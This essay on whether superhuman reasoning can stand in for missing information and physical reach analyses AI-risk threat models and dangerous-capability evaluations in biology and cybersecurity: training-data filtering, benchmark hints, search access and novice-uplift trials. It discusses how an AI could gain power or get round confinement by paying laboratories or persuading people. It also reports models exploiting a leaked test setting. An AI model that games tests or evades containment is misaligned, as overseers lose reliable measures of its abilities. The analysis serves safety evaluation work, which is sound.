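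Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they set different standards. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would have good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's claim that it would think of the theory is stronger than titotal allows. The accelerating spaceship is very close to Einstein's starting thought experiment, in which nobody in a small closed room could distinguish gravity from acceleration. But someone who wants to build a working device needs to know which theory is true. titotal's two example pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

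Chaotic systems are a problem even for someone who knows the right laws. Suppose every bounce in a pinball machine multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by ten (also invented). A player who knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, will be wrong by a centimetre after eight bounces. Measuring ten times more precisely gains one more bounce. More generally, if an initial error δ₀ grows at rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after a time

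T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better calculation does not change any of these quantities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. He calls this one intrinsic complexity. The others are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around physical laws.

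One way to control a chaotic system is to correct it repeatedly instead of predicting it far ahead. A pinball player can keep the ball in play without forecasting ten bounces, but only by seeing the ball and having flippers to hit it. Information and actuation therefore replace a calculation that the player couldn't do. Another way is to choose a goal that doesn't depend on the details, as someone who wants to smash the machine doesn't need to know where the ball will go.

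### A test with knowledge stopped at 1911

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would also test how far reasoning can go when information is held fixed, so it bears on the premises about data and computation. It involves little actuation, since the model only has to write down a theory.

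The date is well chosen, because much of what Einstein used was already in print. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted by an unexplained 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein had published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907. Passing would show that a model could derive the theory from these materials, but not that three frames of video are enough, since the materials include centuries of telescope observations.

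In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that language models would fail. He divides discovery into induction (generalising from many cases), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He thinks a modern model could plausibly do Einstein's deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it has no mechanism for inventing them. The 1911 cutoff makes the problem a little easier than Zahavy's version, because the 1907 paper already contains one of the assumptions.

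Early attempts to get AI to make Einstein-style breakthroughs have mostly failed. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum, but it usually just imitated the physics writing of that period.

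These failures are weak evidence of what a frontier model could do, because limiting the training text to an early period also weakens the model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest historical models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1930. Leading modern models train on many trillions of tokens. Models learn both facts and reasoning from their training text, so having less of it may reduce both. Training only on English text would also leave out Einstein's papers in German.

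*Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Zhang reports that a model meant to know nothing after 1930 could also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because some documents in its text collection had the wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that tests whether a model can recall events from a list of 2,344 between 1700 and 2025. A low score on later events is reassuring only if the model can recall earlier ones, since a model that recalls nothing would also score low.

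Zhang describes a different experiment, in which the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on ample data about the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. So a system can have all the information it needs and still fail because it lacks reasoning skill, though this specialised model is poor evidence about the best general models.

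### Proofs, calculations and experiments in 2026

Reasoning depends least on information access and actuation in mathematics, where the definitions and past results are already in print and acting means writing a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The article also reports proofs from the same ten days that separate major classes of algebraic problems by their difficulty. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

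Progress in mathematics is so fast partly because proof-checking software gives a system feedback on whether each step is valid, quickly and using almost no resources, so the system can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. That feedback counts as information access, but nobody has to build an instrument to get it. The same burst of results included what VentureBeat calls a "candidate" framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. A proof checker could establish whether the framework's mathematics is consistent, but not whether it describes nature correctly.

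Some physics also needs only calculation. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Anthropic's model Claude succeeded about a month later, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. The calculation concerned how particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists study for its mathematics, so no experiment was needed.

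*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a subtler need for information, which is knowing what questions a field cares about. Schwartz, a physicist, worked with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest, so he brought in specialists who had that knowledge of their fields.

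Where scientists have to test ideas physically, AI has sped up the thinking more than the testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying AI outputs.

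The survey recruited scientists from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on their descriptions of their own work rather than measurements. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, also reports that Codreanu's team did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. A long queue may therefore mean that laboratories are slow, or that AI makes mediocre ideas easy to produce. Either way, having more ideas has not yet removed the need to test them, and in physical fields, Gamble writes, checking a model's output means running the experiment.

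Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), as summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), estimates that if AI did all the non-physical work in research, output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If 40% of the work takes as long as before and the rest takes no time, the same people finish 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects. Anthropic's model also makes assumptions about costs, and all of these figures are projections.

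Supporters of the argument can reply that a better reasoner would also choose better experiments. Suppose one of a million candidate designs works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If each test can show whether the right design lies in a given half of the remaining candidates, 20 tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That is far fewer tests, and titotal agrees that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. But someone would still have to run the 20 tests, and real tests are noisier and rarely divide the candidates so neatly.

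Many parallel copies of a system could shorten the wait further, but only if the system had enough laboratories to run tests in parallel. If each test takes a week, 20 tests in sequence take 20 weeks. Twenty laboratories could finish them in one week, provided nobody needed one result to choose the next test, but twenty laboratories are a large amount of actuation. Agents are beginning to gain some actuation in laboratories. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that lets them run several laboratory instruments at once.

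Existing data can sometimes replace new tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science tend to occur in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. A system that predicts a protein's shape without an experiment still relies on many thousands of structures that laboratories measured earlier.

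### Intelligence and power

The premise about turning a narrow channel into real power raises a different problem, because people often define intelligence in a way that already includes power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) starts from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that standard, Patel says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

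Patel's evidence is about humans, who may differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them. Many physicists also don't want to run the world. A reader made a stronger point in reply to Patel. A human leader relies on other people's technical knowledge, but an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. These copies would need much less of the trust and authority that hold human organisations together, but they would still need some way to get outsiders to do things for them.

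Patel doesn't find his own conclusion entirely reassuring. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. In that case, AI systems would gain actuation by selling useful services, and people would grant it willingly. Confining a model doesn't protect against this, because its owners would have strong commercial reasons to release it.

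In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people can make AI more capable without giving it correspondingly more power, and that policy should concentrate on keeping the two separate. They also doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may be right, but an AI might not need that skill. In Yudkowsky's story, the person who mixes the vials has a plausible explanation and a large payment, and so has every reason to think the job is in their interest.

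A related objection applies to Bostrom's superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower could then almost certainly steal money, but that follows largely from the definition. The definition doesn't help judge whether a particular model has reached that level, and the level rises as defenders get better AI.

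The premise about speed depends just as much on the opponent. The senders in Yudkowsky's story think billions of times more slowly than the humans and suspect nothing. A company that knows about this risk can monitor what its model writes, delay its requests or switch it off. Physical steps give the company time to do so, because a synthetic protein, for example, takes days to arrive by post no matter how fast the model thinks.

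### Which harms better reasoning brings closer

The argument that reasoning can replace missing information and physical reach works best for harms that resemble mathematics. Someone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it, test an attack on a private machine, and get a clear result within seconds. Better reasoning could therefore get an attacker much closer to a working attack without any new source of information. The attacker would still have to learn how the victim had set up the program and find a way to reach the victim's copy.

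Reasoning also helps when the necessary facts are public but scattered or hard to understand, and the attacker already has the equipment and materials. A model could then supply the plan. A better plan helps little if the attacker lacks the equipment or materials, as the Livermore physicists lacked plutonium.

Reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed for a weapon whose behaviour nobody has measured, but it probably can't eliminate them. For instance, whether an altered virus would spread between people depends on biological details that the literature may not contain. A threat model should include an estimate of how many tests would remain after an excellent reasoner had discarded the hopeless candidates, and of where the attacker would run them. The number of tests that human researchers have needed in the past is probably an overestimate.

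Harms that require precise control over a chaotic system are further off than a model's test scores might suggest. Steering an economy to a chosen outcome a year ahead, for example, would require continual measurement and correction. But causing a panic among a bank's customers may require only a convincing rumour, and better reasoning could make that possible much sooner.

A system can use money or persuasion to buy or borrow resources it lacks. A developer that considers a model safe because it has no laboratory access should therefore check whether the model or its user could pay a laboratory to do the work. The answer may change when a more capable model replaces the old one, even if the tools stay the same.

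## Tests that change what a model knows or can look up

An experimenter can measure how much a model's success depends on information by giving the same model the same task twice and changing only what it knows or can look up. In the eight-cell test, this means comparing two cells that differ only in information access. Researchers have done this by keeping facts out of a model's training text, adding hints to a task, and switching a search tool on or off. A large difference in scores shows that missing information was limiting the model's performance. A small difference is harder to interpret because the model may already have known the facts or may have lacked the skill to use them.

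### Keeping facts out of the training text

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably, so the surest way to remove knowledge is to train a model without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied whether the text had been filtered.

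The filter searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It flagged the documents that contained enough of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training documents. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to let harmless documents back in during the last phase of training.

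The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to weapon-building, such as which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. They did not test whether the models could help build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers check which one it rates as most probable. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version, with no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

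Anyone who downloads a model can train it further (fine-tune it), so the researchers also tried to restore the filtered knowledge this way. They fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the knowledge throughout, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

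This is good evidence that the facts were missing from the filtered models, not just suppressed. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount the models were trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

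Supplying the missing facts in the prompt bypassed the filter without fine-tuning. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find trivial with the abstract but difficult without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit-breaking still did badly. No safeguard held up against fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

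The filtered and circuit-broken models performed similarly when they answered from memory, but they failed for different reasons. A document supplied the information the filtered models lacked, but it didn't help the circuit-broken models because they had trouble handling the subject at all. An evaluator who tested both only from memory might have concluded that they were equally safe to connect to a search engine.

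Each question was trivial with the abstract in view, so the open-book test mainly measured reading. In a real project, a model would have to find many documents, combine them and notice what they left out, and a filtered model might lack the background to do that. The test also doesn't show whether a better reasoner could have worked out the missing facts without any documents. The researchers deliberately kept these models weak, training them only until they reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. A frontier model with the same gap in its training might derive some of the facts from general biology, much as a model in the proposed 1911 test would have to derive general relativity from earlier physics.

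O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the missing facts with a search tool could use that tool without the model. But a model that reads well could still help a novice understand the documents the search finds. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could filter sensitive facts out of the training data and connect the model to a database of those facts only when it serves trusted users. The company could then grant or withdraw access to the information.

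Other attempts at filtering have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 with models of up to 500 million parameters, trained to imitate other models on filtered data. Two other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text instead of technical facts, and found that their safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. When they published in August 2025, several leading companies had said they filtered training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

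### Hints in security benchmarks

Adding information is easier than removing it, because it takes a longer prompt instead of a new model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The benchmark has four levels, which give the agent progressively more information.

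| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code before the repair |
| 1 | The same, and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | The same, and a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | The same, and the repair itself, with the repaired code |

GPT-4.1, running in the OpenHands agent framework, succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1. Adding the description, which has a median length of 24 words, therefore multiplied the success rate by about 2.7. Adding the crash record and the repair raised it much further.

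Part of the difference between the lowest two levels comes from the scoring. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only if its input stops working once one particular flaw is repaired. An agent that finds a different flaw, perhaps an equally dangerous one, scores nothing. The description therefore tells the agent which flaw earns credit and also helps the agent find it. A real attacker may not care which flaw it finds.

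Sources disagree about whether the later hints count as information. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses only level 1 because levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider level 3 realistic because attackers routinely study a published repair and then attack people who haven't installed it. Both are right about what the hint contains, since a repair is a document that an attacker can obtain and also a record of reasoning that someone else has already done. A high score at level 3 is therefore weaker evidence of the model's own skill.

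Wang and colleagues also held the information fixed and varied how much the model reasoned before acting. On 300 of the level 1 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly. In a separate search for new flaws in 431 projects, where the models had source code but no description, GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22. But the researchers varied the hints with GPT-4.1 and the reasoning setting with other models, so the results can't show whether extra reasoning helps more or less when the agent has a good description. A threat model needs to account for that interaction.

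*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of the same design to test agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The agent receives the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting, which simulates a flaw nobody has reported yet. Richard Fang and colleagues studied agents in both situations in 2024, but on fewer flaws.

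Published results conflict on whether the description roughly doubled the success rate or made almost no difference. In their results section, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, after five attempts, succeeded on up to 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it, but their introduction gives 13% as the figure with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which builds agents that revise their own methods, lists the original results as at most 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. With 40 tasks, the difference between 10% and 12.5% is one task. *CyberEvolver* also notes that a later audit found problems with the validity of the original evaluation.

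One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description. CVE-Bench gives credit for any of eight kinds of successful attack, whichever flaw the agent uses, and AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In CyberGym, finding an easier flaw would have scored zero. Blackwell's theorem says that extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it perfectly. AutoGPT's result is consistent with the theorem because the agent could have ignored the description but apparently let it narrow the search.

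By September 2026 these benchmarks were too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists CVE-Bench among the tests the company has retired because its models score too near the top for the results to be useful. One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. It gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw, the fix, and the program before and after the fix, which is close to CyberGym's level 3. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Because the model had all of these hints, its perfect score doesn't show which ones it needed.

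Astra still outperforms its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that supply less information. In Sandbox Bench, where a model gets source code and has to find the flaw itself, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a finished program operates without its source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of those tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and forbade the supervising experts to offer ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Not having a description of the flaw probably holds back the strongest models much less than it did GPT-4.1.

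In biology, varying how much experimental data a model receives is the counterpart to giving it graded hints. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra got packaging measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy and had to rank 1,100 more by how well they would package. It could search the web and run programs. It scored 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A simple baseline scored 0.288, and OpenAI treats a score of 0.600 as a warning sign. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so the two models did about equally well on this test despite a large gap between them on security tasks.

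A comparison with fewer measurements would show how much the data contributed and help people decide whether to keep such data out of training sets. Another OpenAI test comes closer to this comparison. The model predicts how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve over 30 days, and receives each day's genetic sequences before predicting what follows. Astra scored 13.13 overall, against a warning level of 9.40 (lower is better). Reporting scores for each day would show how quickly the model's predictions improve with more observations, and whether a better model needs fewer of them.

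### Search on and search off

System cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model, contain little information about how much web search adds to a dangerous-capability score. OpenAI doesn't describe running any dangerous-capability test on GPT-6 Astra both with and without search. Astra had web access when it attacked the browser and when it ranked the virus shells. It had none in ExploitGym, where the task is to produce working attacks on 869 known flaws, or in the tests by Irregular, an outside security company. The gap between the scores with and without web access would mostly reflect differences between the tasks.

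OpenAI's offline version of ExploitGym also prevents the agent from installing software during a run, which makes it harder for the agent to cheat or escape its test environment. Running the same tasks online would isolate the effect of search only if installation stayed blocked.

Google's main comparison with the web estimates how much Gemini 3 Pro helps a person who already has internet access, as trials with internet-only control groups also do. It doesn't estimate what web access adds to the model. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and compared what they got with a summary of what the internet alone provides. They found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer current, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon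 that Google updated in October 2026.

For general benchmarks, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares models only without extra tool calls, to keep the comparison fair. This holds outside information constant across models, but the comparison leaves out tool use, which is how many people use them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises its cyber results by comparing models with one another, reporting, for example, that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the tests. Such a comparison changes only the model, so it can't show how much either model relied on what it could look up.

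An invented example shows what companies would learn from running both conditions.

| | Search off | Search on | What search adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Newer model | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| What the newer model adds | 25 points | 10 points | |

A company that published only the results with search would report a 10-point rise, and one that published only the results without search would report a 25-point rise. The 10-point rise is the relevant figure if attackers will use a product that can browse. The 25-point rise matters if the company was relying on keeping the model offline for safety, because the newer model performs almost as well offline as the older one did online. A company would need both sets of results to notice this.

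Evaluators also don't always know what information they have supplied. In a now-retired protein test, OpenAI gave models five candidate molecules without telling them that exactly one would bind to the target. Some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Astra still scored zero on the test, but a similar leak in another test could raise a model's score without the evaluators knowing.

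### Recalling an answer and working it out

When a model succeeds without a document or a search tool, it may have remembered the answer from training or worked it out, and only the ability to work out answers helps with a problem that nobody has solved. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from memorisation and from what it calls comprehension. Memorisation reproduces text almost word for word and usually fails if the wording changes much, while comprehension survives rewording but still relies on learned associations. According to the paper, a model can pass many supposed tests of reasoning through either memorisation or comprehension. One example is a question from a set on logical fallacies, which mostly requires the model to name a known fallacy.

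Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how hard it can be to tell recall from reasoning by the result alone. On one task, OpenAI gave the model a description of a 2023 flaw and its fix, but the model failed to build a working attack from them. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, used that one to take control of the program, and received full credit. OpenAI thinks that memories of old flaws may have inflated the whole score. The model still needed some reasoning to recognise that the other flaw would work and turn it into an attack.

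Evaluators usually guard against recall by testing on material that appeared after the model's training data ends. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The original version gives partial credit for steps towards an attack, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full success, so Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% can't be attributed entirely to recall. Astra still does much better than Sol on the newer flaws, which neither model is likely to have seen in training.

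Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by splitting CyberGym at each model's cutoff date and scoring both parts the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and o4-mini all scored slightly higher on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but with only 142 newer flaws, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). At level 0, GPT-4.1 solved five of those 142, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the full benchmark. There is little sign here that memorizing specific flaws raised the scores. A date split can't detect help from memorized techniques, though, since a new flaw may closely resemble an old one.

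Unpublished material serves the same purpose when dates don't help. OpenAI has two troubleshooting tests, one on well-known published laboratory protocols and one on protocols that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not available online. Astra scored 41.4% on the published protocols and 48.4% on the unpublished ones. If it had relied mainly on remembered protocols, it would more likely have done better on the published ones. The two tests differ in difficulty, but Astra also did better on the unpublished protocols relative to experts. Only the top fifth of experts reached 54% on the published protocols, and Astra scored below that. On the unpublished ones the same level was 36.4%, and Astra scored above it. Astra also refused many questions, so both scores probably understate what it could do.

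Evaluators can also give the model facts that it might otherwise remember. In a test on a well-studied human protein, OpenAI supplies laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations, asks the model to predict the rest, and excludes the well-studied mutations from scoring. A model that remembers the literature then has little advantage over one that doesn't. Astra scored 0.40 and a version without safety refusals scored 0.35, both below the warning level of 0.60.

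Researchers have also tried to separate recall from reasoning inside the model. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) used 30 questions that needed only stored facts and 30 puzzles, some from the International Linguistics Olympiad, solvable from the examples given. Disabling the parts of the network associated with recall sharply reduced factual accuracy and left reasoning unaffected, and disabling the parts associated with reasoning did the opposite. This suggests that recall and reasoning rely on partly different components. But 60 questions is a very small sample, and the researchers chose each question to test either recall or reasoning as purely as possible, whereas planning an attack would require both.

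Switching a model's written reasoning on and off seems a more practical way to isolate reasoning skill, since the stored facts stay the same. But *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that the switch also changes which of those facts the model can recall. With reasoning on, models answered factual questions that they otherwise almost never got right. Questions that needed several steps benefited no more than simple ones, so the models weren't mainly deriving the answers. Most of the gain came from recalling related facts first, which helped the models recall the answer.

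Some of GPT-5's rise from 7.7% to 22.0% on CyberGym may have come from remembering more about the software or similar flaws, and the rest from better planning. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The effect of reasoning on recall varies widely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to prompts for models that already reason, and one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, gained only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The added words didn't help on mathematics, and the authors think this is because training had already taught the models to reason well there. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked models 1,094 questions on which sources give differing accounts, and checked whether they recalled all the accounts. Reasoning helped some models considerably, but it sometimes led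 a model to settle on one account as the consensus and omit the other.

In the same study, open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.48% of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38% of the time. An evaluator who replaces a small model with a large one to measure the effect of better reasoning will therefore usually add a lot of stored information too.

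*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to make models label each step of their work as memory or reasoning, and concludes that its findings don't imply a strict separation between the two. Threat models may not need a complete separation. Evaluators mostly need to know whether a model would still succeed if particular facts were missing, which they can test directly with a filtered model. If those facts were filtered out of a frontier-scale model's training data, any correct answer it gave without looking things up would have to come from derivation, a lucky guess, or a document the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, but at 6.9 billion parameters these are too weak to show what a frontier model could derive.

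## Trials that compare written answers with laboratory work

Even when a model answers a biology question correctly, someone still has to do the laboratory work, and that person may misunderstand the advice, or follow it faithfully and still let the cells die. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices, people with little or no experience of such work. In one, novices solved problems on a computer, and access to models roughly quadrupled their odds of being right. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with models completed the main tasks no more often than those without.

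### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long coding task, either with models or without. Everyone could search the web. Those using models could also consult several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

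Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). If p₁ is the chance of a correct answer with models and p₀ the chance without them, then

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. Most answers were still wrong.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. Each list has at least four statements, so random guessing gets at most about 6% of the questions right. Novices with web access but no models scored 5.1%, so the web seems to have helped them very little. Novices with models scored 27.7%, and expert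 virologists scored 22.2%. When the test came out, o3 outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the written sets. The result shows that a novice with a model can outscore an unaided expert who has less time, but not that the novice has become an expert.

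The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with models, and on another set the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think people add more on open-ended questions like these. But this result supports their explanation only weakly, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

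The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found a similar odds ratio in a test of planning. Non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those using the internet alone. Anthropic ran its own trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues note that the improvement it found contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In all of these studies, participants produced only a written answer, a plan or a program.

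### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how well novices do laboratory work. The researchers worked with Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, and recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

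The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers chose safe materials for each task and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could produce anything dangerous from the work.

Participants received a goal for each task and no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't get help from anyone else. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

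Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no models (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models either reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

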